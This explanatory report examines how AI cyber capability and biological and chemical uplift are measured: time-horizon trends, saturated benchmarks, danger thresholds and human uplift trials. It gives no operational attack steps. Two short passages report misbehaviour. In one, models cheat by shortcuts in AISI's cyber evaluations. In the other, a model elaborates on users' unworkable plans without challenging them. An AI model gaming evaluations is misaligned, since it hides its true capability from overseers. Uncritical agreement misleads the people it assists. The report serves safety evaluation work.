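AISI applies the same method to its narrow cyber suite in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The suite's tasks test skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and attacking websites. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It focuses on the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that resemble those in the suite and take an expert 16 minutes.

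In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. AISI fitted the trend to only a few models, but leaving out any one of them kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

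Other researchers found similar rates with different tasks. Peters (2025) used five existing benchmarks and estimated a doubling time of about 5 months, though the best models at the time had a 50% horizon of only 6 minutes. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. The doubling times in these studies are closer to each other than the horizons are, because each horizon depends on the tasks chosen and on how much computing the model may use.

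### How the ladder ran out

The narrow suite's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. AISI reported that success rates without the limit were too high for it to calculate a horizon.

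METR had the same trouble with software. In January 2026 it was already warning that its updated suite had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Public cyber benchmarks saturated earlier. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that the company considered these benchmarks "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025. Armadin sells automated attack testing, so it benefits if customers distrust the public tests, but its view is consistent with Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to stop using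 its own cyber tests to track progress. Private tests did not stay difficult for much longer. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the best models scored near zero on the hardest tier until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn.

AISI's token limit makes the tasks harder and so lowers every model's score. This keeps the ladder usable by restoring some headroom, and it makes new models comparable with old ones. But the lower scores understate what a model can do for anyone willing to pay for more computing. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the larger limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, a small sum for a serious attacker. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million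 tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to change a judgment about whether it has crossed a threshold.

A token limit affects the longest tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, found that the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a human would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one and billions for a week's work. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' estimated 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, so the horizon doubled in about five-eighths of the time. These are the latest cyber horizons AISI has published.

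The 14-hour figure is longer than any task in the suite, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the last measured point. AISI also used a modified fit that limits extreme estimates. The 2-hour figure is surprisingly low given Mythos Preview's perfect record on eight-hour tasks with the same token limit. One likely reason is that AISI fitted one curve to all the tasks, so failures on short but difficult tasks lower the estimate.

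### What a perfect score can show

When a system solves every task, its score sets a minimum for its ability but no maximum. Suppose a system solves six out of six tasks that each take an expert exactly eight hours, and the slope is again 0.7. The table gives the chance of this result for systems with different true horizons.

| True 50% horizon | Chance of solving all six |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.6% |
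| 16 hours | 9% |
| 32 hours | 27% |
| 128 hours | 70% |
| 1,024 hours | 96% |

By the usual 5% standard, the perfect score rules out a horizon shorter than about 12 hours. It can't rule out any longer horizon, because a perfect score becomes more likely as the horizon grows. If the danger threshold were a 50% horizon of four hours, testers would know that the system's horizon was at least three times the threshold, but it could be thirty or three hundred times.

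Running the same six tasks again would help little, since a system that solves a task once usually solves it every time. Testers need tasks that the system fails, both to set an upper limit and to estimate the slope. AISI says its tasks were not long enough to show how quickly the new models' reliability would decline.

Even the minimum holds only if the successes were genuine. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model got one of the six answers by a shortcut, testers would have to exclude that task, and the minimum would fall.

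Systems that solve every task may still differ in how many tokens they need, and AISI found that newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens than older ones. Researchers can also combine many tests into one scale, on which the harder tests separate the best models and the easier ones separate the rest. Epoch AI did this with about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025. That result is easy to understand, but it only compares the model with other models. To measure how far a model exceeds a danger threshold, researchers would still have to place the threshold on the same scale.

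### Where to put the danger threshold

Testers can keep measuring excess for long only if the threshold is far below the top of the ladder. AISI's top task takes 12 hours. If danger began at a horizon of one hour, the ladder would extend about 3.6 doublings above the threshold, enough for nearly 17 months of progress at the February rate. If danger began at eight hours, it would extend 0.6 of a doubling, enough for less than three months. Both periods would be shorter in practice, because estimates become unreliable before a model reaches the last task.

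Evaluators can't tell from the ladder alone whether to set the threshold at one hour or eight. Irregular treats this choice as a separate exercise called threat modelling, in which analysts work out what an attacker would need to cause a particular harm. Several combinations of skills may be sufficient, and a system is dangerous if it has any one of them. For example, a system that can only write convincing fraudulent emails poses no risk of a fully autonomous attack on a large company, but the risk rises sharply if it also has basic knowledge of how to exploit flaws and move between machines. This is hard to express as one level on one ladder, because a small improvement in a different skill may make the email-writing system dangerous.

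Irregular wants each organisation to tailor its threat models to its own priorities, so a bank and a government could set the threshold at different levels. AI developers set thresholds in their own policies. AISI publishes its time horizons without saying what length would be dangerous, and says the evidence cannot show when AI will reach any particular threshold. Axios reports that US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most capable models. Secrecy would make it harder for models to learn the answers in training, but it would prevent outsiders from checking where the government had set the threshold.

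Human time also measures effort rather than harm. An expert might spend ten hours on a tedious puzzle of no use to an attacker, and ten minutes on a step that gives access to a whole network. Nor is human time a perfect guide to how difficult a task is for AI. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by AISI, reports that in April 2026 an early version of Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. A newer version, tested soon afterwards, had a perfect score on the six longest tasks. The change of version may explain some of the difference. But AISI has more expert-level tasks, which demand the most skill, than tasks that take an expert at least eight hours, so some expert-level tasks must take less time than that.

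Equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for those systems. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Nobody knows whether there is a similar range above one day in which longer tasks are barely harder. The relationship between human time and difficulty also varies by field. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because of the models' poor visual perception. An eight-hour threshold based on software results may therefore not mean the same in biology.

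The skill levels can also mislead because they show who could do a task without AI. In experiments described in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, novices and technical users with eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025 still found the harder hacking challenges very difficult. People without any cyber expertise can now solve all of them with AI agents. An "expert-level" task may therefore now be one that almost anybody can complete with AI, and most capability thresholds are more about who can do a task with AI than who could do it without.

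### Tasks beyond the experts

Researchers are adding harder tasks to their tests, mostly by making the tasks longer. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR's new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. On these, the best models could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to a press account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). AISI now tests cyber capabilities with simulations of whole networks. It spent five months building the hardest of these, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

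The highest level in AISI's narrow suite is still that of a human expert, and Irregular designed its hard tier for people with advanced or expert skills. Lengthening a task from a day to a week doesn't put it beyond a good professional. A level above the experts would need tasks that experts fail. Such tasks are a problem for any difficulty scale based on human completion time, because no time can be measured if no human finishes.

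Statistical methods offer a partial solution. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates a task's difficulty from which models succeed on it and converts that estimate into human hours, so nobody has to time an expert. The same approach could estimate the difficulty of a task that no expert can solve, provided that some models solve it and others don't, though the conversion into hours would be an extrapolation. If every model failed the task, the method could show only that it is harder than the others.

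Testers also have to be able to check the answers to such tasks. Hacking exercises make this easier because the system either obtains a hidden piece of text or doesn't, so testers can check the result even if they couldn't obtain the text unaided. Epoch AI's MirrorCode, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, has a similar advantage because the original program shows what the copy should do. AISI reports that one recent model, using up to a billion tokens, made progress on it that would have taken a human engineer weeks. Larger programs could make the test much harder, but it would still measure skill at building software, which is only part of what an attacker needs.

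## Uplift trials with written tasks

A difficulty ladder measures what an AI system can do alone, but most biological thresholds concern what a person can do with its help. Uplift trials measure this. In a written trial, one group can use AI and the internet, while a control group can use only the internet. Participants in both groups answer the same questions or write a plan for the same project. Experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them.

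If researchers assign people at random, only chance can make one group more capable than the other at the start, so the difference in scores estimates what the AI added. Blind grading keeps the experts' opinions of AI from affecting the scores.

A good plan is weaker evidence of danger than a completed task because the plan is never carried out. The grader has to predict whether it would work, and may miss a mistake that would ruin the experiment, or may penalise a gap that the writer would have filled after one failed attempt. Even a perfect plan doesn't show that the writer could do the practical work, which laboratory trials test. A model that mainly helps people write convincing documents could do well in a written trial, but such a model should fail a rule-in evaluation.

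### Novices answering biology questions

The first trials found little uplift. In 2024 the research organisation RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and some with an AI model from summer 2023 as well. Gupta and colleagues report that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three). In a similar OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students, GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage, which was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. A later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), also calls the evidence of uplift from early controlled studies limited. But with only 15 teams, RAND's trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the models it used refused some of the participants' requests.

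Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect with 2025 models. ("In silico" means on a computer rather than in a laboratory.) They gave 57 novices tasks from eight sets, with time limits from 90 minutes to 13 hours. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer exercise each, with or without AI. The AI group could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The control group had to avoid even the AI summaries in search results. Most of the sets had fixed answers, which makes the scores more objective than grades for a plan but also means the study mainly tested knowledge and problem-solving.

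The study's main result is that the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with AI as for those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.4. That is a large improvement, though novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. On questions about working with human pathogens, novices with AI scored 0.413, experts 0.310 and novices without AI 0.104. On a virology test, the same groups scored 0.277, 0.222 and 0.051. Experts scored higher than novices with AI in molecular biology, 0.325 to 0.253. But experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and novices had up to 90, so the extra time may explain some of the lead that novices with AI had over experts. Novices without AI had the same limit as those with it, so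 time can't explain the gap between those two groups.

The best model working alone usually scored higher than novices using AI. In molecular biology it scored 0.492, almost twice the novices' score. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, on which novices with AI scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure how to interpret differences between models. On many questions they would probably have scored higher by trusting the best model. The trial therefore gives a lower bound on how much these models could help a more skilful user.

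AI made no significant difference on the set that most resembled a real project, a six-part virology design exercise with a 13-hour limit. Participants with AI scored 0.534 and those without it scored 0.582. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, which suggests that part of AI's advantage on other tasks came from finding information. But Zhang and colleagues had accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is weak evidence either way. Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio and two universities, says in its summary that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks. That was true of a DNA design exercise, where participants scored 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without it, but not of the virology exercise, which was the longest task.

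A score on separate questions can be a poor guide to success in a project that requires many correct answers in a row. Suppose a project has five steps, each as hard as one of the human-pathogen questions, and one wrong answer ruins it. If the answers are independent, a novice with AI would get all five right about 1.2% of the time, and a novice without AI about 0.001% of the time. The AI would multiply the chance of success almost a thousandfold, but nearly everyone would still fail. In real projects, success is more likely when people can notice a mistake and try again. Participants with AI in this study were poor at noticing mistakes, scoring only about 0.45 even when they were 100% confident.

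### Expert trials and fatal errors

For its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists without weapons experience 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point rubric and checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

The 12 participants with Mythos Preview had a mean score of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for the six with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. But no participant produced a complete protocol, and even the best attempt contained two critical failures.

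| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Mythos Preview did about as well alone as the biologists did with its help, much as in the novice study. The table also shows how noisy small trials are. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5, but its users made more critical errors. They had three days to use their 16 hours, while the Opus 4.5 group had four days, which may explain part of the difference.

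Anthropic would have treated an average below 1.8 critical failures per protocol, or 10% of the 18 possible, as notable. A protocol with even one critical failure would not work. If the failures were equally likely and independent, about 85% of protocols would contain at least one at an average of 1.8, and more than 99% would at the observed average of 4.3. Failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols, so the true share with none could be higher than this implies. The share of protocols with no critical failures is more relevant to a danger threshold than the average number of failures. None of the 12 protocols was free of them, which by the usual 5% standard rules out only a true failure-free share above about 22%.

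Neither the score nor its ratio to the control group's score is a good measure of how far a model exceeds the threshold. An earlier trial with Opus 4.5 found about 1.97-fold uplift over its control group. The scores in the Mythos Preview trial give a ratio of only 1.73, although the protocols had fewer critical failures. The ratio can fall when a new control group does better, even if the model has improved. The control group's score also limits how high the ratio can go. When that score is 0.37, perfect protocols would give a ratio of only 2.7.

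In a separate trial, ten PhD-level biologists with access to Mythos Preview each planned a scenario for a biological catastrophe. A single plan could have met the mark if graders judged that the model had substantially improved it and that someone could credibly carry it out. No plan met both conditions. Graders found that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it, which could make a plan longer and more detailed but no more likely to succeed.

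### Trials since the summer of 2026

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a trial in which seven PhD chemists had the model and three had only the internet. The company reports significant uplift, but three people are a very small control group. The planned attacks were plausible on paper, but they depended on untested physics, and the model could not solve the problems of scaling up production. In a biology trial, each of five teams had a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

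The same card describes an exercise in which biologists, each paired with an AI expert, designed a strategy for protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three teams had specialists in plant disease, three had general microbiologists, and all six had access to the model. Two of the general teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had made up for the difference in specialist knowledge. But if the teams were equally good, general teams would take the top two places one time in five by chance. This exercise also had no team working without AI, so it tested whether AI can replace specialist knowledge, not how much AI helps beyond what the internet provides.

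Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September, and this time the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three general ones. Graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams' work from the general teams'. The September card lists uplift trials among the company's methods, but the only human testing results it reports are from this exercise and from ratings by experts and by science fellows at the company. None of these results include a comparison with an internet-only group. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment.

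Without a control group, graders have to estimate what people could have done without AI. In June, graders estimated that the crop strategies would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without it. For the research reports that teams wrote with the newer Mythos 5.2 in November, the average estimate was 15 days. The newer model was probably not less useful, so the gap likely reflects differences in the tasks or the graders. The estimates therefore can't be used to tell whether uplift grew or shrank between June and November.

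### A threshold for material uplift

Researchers who measure a difference against a control group still have to decide how large a difference matters. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, set out rules for deciding this in a July 2026 study. Its 527 participants planned simulated attacks in four domains. In most domains, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a relevant degree. People with less training might be unable to act on a model's advice, and those with more might not need it.

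They divided the participants in each domain into three groups. One group planned for a day with only the internet and returned on a second day to revise their plans with the model. The second group planned with only the internet and did not return, and the third had the model from the start. This gives two comparisons:

- The effect on creating a plan is the difference between the third group's plans and all the plans written without the model.
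- The effect on improving a plan is the difference between the first group's original and revised versions.

A model might help a person who has no idea where to begin but distract someone who already has a reasonable plan. In at least one domain, the two effects were statistically significant in opposite directions, so a trial that combined them could have found no overall effect.

Creating a plan is a cleaner comparison than revising one, where some of the improvement may have come from the extra time rather than the model. Participants had six hours on the first day and four more on the second, and nobody revised a plan with only the internet.

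The framework counts uplift as material if it passes two tests on the same measure, such as the accuracy of one stage of the plan. The difference must be statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for multiple comparisons, and it must be at least 10% of the measure's range. The uplift must pass both tests for creating plans and for improving them. This makes a false alarm less likely, as a rule-in evaluation requires, but uplift from a model that greatly helped people create plans would not count if the model did nothing to help them improve existing ones.

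The 10% rule is also insensitive to large relative changes in small probabilities. Some measures are an expert's estimate, from 0 to 100%, of the chance that an attack would succeed. A rise from 50% to 60% would count, but a rise from 2% to 8% would not, even though it would quadruple the estimated chance of success.

Only the radiological domain showed material uplift, mainly in the technical parts of newly created plans. Graders rated the model's instruction as at least equivalent to an expert's in 68% of radiological cases and 69% of chemical ones, so nobody could have predicted from these ratings which of the two domains would show uplift. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its content filters, and the new version no longer exceeded the thresholds.

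### Pass marks and graders

Gupta and colleagues also set pass marks for how likely the plans were to succeed, using a database of past plots. About 55% of the chemical plots led to someone using the weapon, compared with 7% of the radiological ones, and they used these percentages as the pass marks. The radiological plans passed with an average estimated chance of 23%, while the chemical plans failed with 11%. The radiological plans would have failed the chemical standard too. It is odd to set a lower standard for a type of attack because past attempts usually failed, and the 7% comes from only three cases out of 42.

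Graders can disagree by more than the effect a trial is designed to measure. Technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties from the biological plans at 2.6%, while experts in terrorism and security put it at 19.6%. The framework uses the lower estimate, so the plans fell short of the 4% pass mark. They would have passed if it had used the average of the two, 11%.

This kind of disagreement does less harm to a comparison between groups. If the same graders are equally strict with both groups, their strictness cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. Disagreement matters much more when researchers compare a score with a fixed mark, or when they have only a few graders and no control group. In the September chemistry ratings for Mythos 5.1, for instance, the difference between one expert's score of 0 and two scores of 3 could not cancel out this way.

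Blind grading is also hard to guarantee because AI-assisted writing has a recognisable style. In the novice study, Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with AI were about 38 words longer, contained more step-by-step lists and were slightly less clear. Facilitators in the Amazon trial removed phrases such as "the LLM told me", but a grader might still recognise the style or mistake length for completeness. Graders were told not to penalise brief notes that included the necessary steps, which partly addressed this problem.

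They also told graders to rate each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded. This shows where the model helped and prevents one early mistake from making all the later ratings zero. But a model could then show material uplift at a late stage that nobody using it would reach. Graders also rated each plan as a whole, and those ratings bear more directly on whether the model is dangerous.

### Novices or experts

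The uplift a trial measures also depends on who takes part. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by only 0.25. This suggests that experts may gain more, though neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 helped chemists more when they had more expertise. An expert can ask better questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer.

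Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns people with basic technical training, but its protocol trial used biologists with PhDs. Their success would not have shown that less trained people could succeed. Their failure is more informative, because if PhD biologists fail a task with AI, less trained people will probably fail it with the same AI. For this threshold, the trial therefore works better as a rule-out evaluation. Success by novices would be much stronger evidence of danger, but a trial with novices may find no uplift until a model is far past the point where it could help a trained person.

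Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a trial in which 20 novices with no science background had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous historical virus. Half used Beam, the company's new open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and half used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Individual parts of the plan counted for 80% of the score, and how far the plan progressed through the stages in order counted for 20%, so a plan with a fatal early gap could still earn marks for its later parts.

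Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi user's score of 56 accounted for about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it had no group without AI. At most, it could show whether Beam adds to the help people can already get from Kimi K3, and ten people per group are too few to show even that with confidence. The score of 56 is arguably the most important result, since an attack might need only one capable user, but the trial can't show whether that person would have done as well with a search engine.

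## Uplift trials in the laboratory

In a laboratory trial, novices carry out a harmless version of the work rather than just describing it in a written plan, and only some of them are allowed to use AI. There have been very few such trials because they are slow to run. The largest found no significant benefit from mid-2025 AI models, and researchers disagree about how reassuring that is.

### The Active Site trial

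Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial with 153 novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the design and results. Luca Righetti, one of the paper's senior authors, had called for this kind of trial in 2024.

The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. Half came from biological fields and most were undergraduates, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They were therefore a little less trained than the people described in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, who might have an undergraduate science degree.

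The trial had five tasks. Three of them, which Hong and colleagues call the core sequence, model the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless and could not replicate by itself. The success rates below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and, for the core sequence, from Hong and colleagues' paper.

| Task | What participants had to do | With AI | Internet only |
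|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | Measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | Keep human cells alive and growing through three transfers | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | Assemble two specified pieces of DNA without errors | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | Get cells to produce enough of the harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | Measure the amount of RNA in an unknown sample | 10% | 7% |
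| Whole core sequence | Succeed at all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and nobody taught them to use the equipment. They had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Both groups could search the internet, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions or contact anyone for help. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning their group.

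The team registered its main outcome in advance and mixed the two groups' samples so that assessors could not tell whose work they were judging. It later lowered the pass mark for virus production, because participants had received too little DNA to reach the original one, and switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers. It made both changes before learning which participants had used AI, so it could not have chosen them to favour one group.

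This trial was less demanding than the one Righetti had proposed in 2024. The laboratory was fully equipped, the materials were already there, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a single project. Even if many had succeeded, critics could have objected that an attacker would also have to equip a laboratory, obtain materials and combine the tasks. For the same reasons, failure in these conditions is more reassuring than failure in a garage would have been. However, an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for advice.

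### The results

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter of the rate without AI or raising it to about 2.6 times that rate.

None of the individual tasks showed a significant difference either. Cell culture came closest, with success rates of 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a difference that was significant when considered alone (p = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and comparing only people who kept attending loses some of the protection that random assignment gives. AI users also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on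 average.

In the control group, about one novice in 15 completed the core sequence in eight weeks using only the internet. Before the trial there was no good estimate of this baseline, and experts had disagreed widely about it.

### How large an effect the trial could detect

A trial's power is the probability that it finds a significant difference when there is a real difference of a given size. For comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

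n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for a benefit from AI, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. With a control rate of 6.6%, the formula gives these numbers:

| True completion rate with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 9.9% (1.5 times the control rate) | about 860 |
| 13.2% (twice) | about 250 |
| 20% (three times) | about 76 |
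| 27% (four times) | about 38 |

The trial was therefore large enough to detect a tripling of the completion rate but far too small to detect a doubling. A two-sided test, which can detect harm as well as benefit, would need about 318 people per group to detect a doubling. The exact test the team used needs slightly larger groups than the formula gives. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

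The researchers had planned for much higher success rates. From pilot work, they estimated that 18.8% of novices would complete the core sequence with the internet and 40.4% with AI, and 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. Cloning and virus production were far harder for novices than they had expected from the pilots.

Despite its low power, the trial provides some evidence against large effects. Four successes with AI and five without are about 2.6 times as probable if AI makes no difference as they are if it doubles the completion rate. For a tripling, this likelihood ratio is about seven. (Each figure assumes whichever control rate fits the data best.) Strong evidence usually requires a ratio of 10, so the result is weak evidence against a doubling and moderate evidence against a tripling. The ratio passes 10 only for larger effects, such as a quadrupling.

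### Why so few people finished

To complete a sequence of tasks, a person has to succeed at every one. If success at one task had no bearing on success at another, multiplying the control group's rates of 55%, 18% and 12% would give a completion rate of 1.2%. The AI group's rates would give 2.0%.

The real figures were several times higher because people who are good at one laboratory task tend to be good at others, and because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Still, the numbers were so small that chance could have determined which group did better. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus and 12 completed the cloning, but only four completed everything. In the control group, nine produced the virus, 14 completed the cloning, and five completed everything. If two more of the AI users who produced the virus had also completed the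 cloning, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate.

A trial can detect smaller relative differences when the outcome is common. With a control rate of 55%, a trial of this size has 80% power to detect a rise to about 74%, a risk ratio of only 1.3. Researchers therefore also measure partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks, all except micropipetting, into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group reached each one. The AI group was ahead at every step except the last step of cloning.

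This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a small early lead can keep one group ahead at every later step. Hong and colleagues allowed for this with a model that used only the furthest step each person reached. The estimated probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks.

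Some of the steps also measure activity more than skill. Participants completed the first step of each task by reporting that they had started it, and the second step of cloning by requesting materials, whether or not they were the right ones. A model that gives people the confidence to begin would raise scores on these steps without making anyone more likely to finish. Partial progress can show where AI helps, but a capability threshold usually concerns the finished product.

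Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks to estimate the effect of AI on a typical laboratory task of this kind. They estimated a 1.42-fold gain in success, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that the true effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they registered in advance.

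The 1.42-fold gain applies to a single task. If AI gave the same independent gain on three tasks in a row, the chance of completing all three would rise almost threefold, because 1.42³ is about 2.9. The model's estimate for the core sequence was lower, at 1.32, because AI users did no better than the control group at cloning. Still, a modest gain per task can compound into a large one over a long project, so an upper limit of 2.6 for a single task is not an upper limit for the whole project.

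### What forecasters expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran before the results were known. The institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete the core sequence.

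| Median prediction | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group expected AI to help more than it did. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual rates, mainly because they overestimated how well novices would do with or without AI. Their medians imply the smallest relative gain from AI, about 1.3-fold, compared with twofold for the superforecasters. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between them are noisy.

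The virologists' mistake is relevant to written trials, in which experts judge whether a novice's plan would work. If specialists overestimate novices' practical skill by a factor of four or more, they may also overrate novices' plans. A developer that relies on expert opinion because its model has saturated the automated tests has the same problem.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered a second survey. They estimated the risk that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. After they learned the results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

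They also estimated the risk for other possible results. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. On these figures, a tenfold rise in novices' success rate, from 5% to 50%, would make an outbreak only about four times as likely. These estimates are guesses about a very rare event, but they are among the few attempts to convert the size of a trial's result into an amount of risk.

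### The Los Alamos pilot

Before Active Site published its results, a much smaller trial had suggested the opposite. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never worked in a biology laboratory, and asked them to make bacteria produce a harmless protein over three days. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) presents the laboratory's partnership with OpenAI as groundwork for safeguards.

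On the first attempt, three of the five AI users finished, compared with one of the five in the control group. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. After a second attempt, four of the AI users had finished. The control group's final figure is unclear because the paper gives it as three of five but also reports that only one more person succeeded the second time, which would make it two. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so neither group's success rate shows what novices could do alone.

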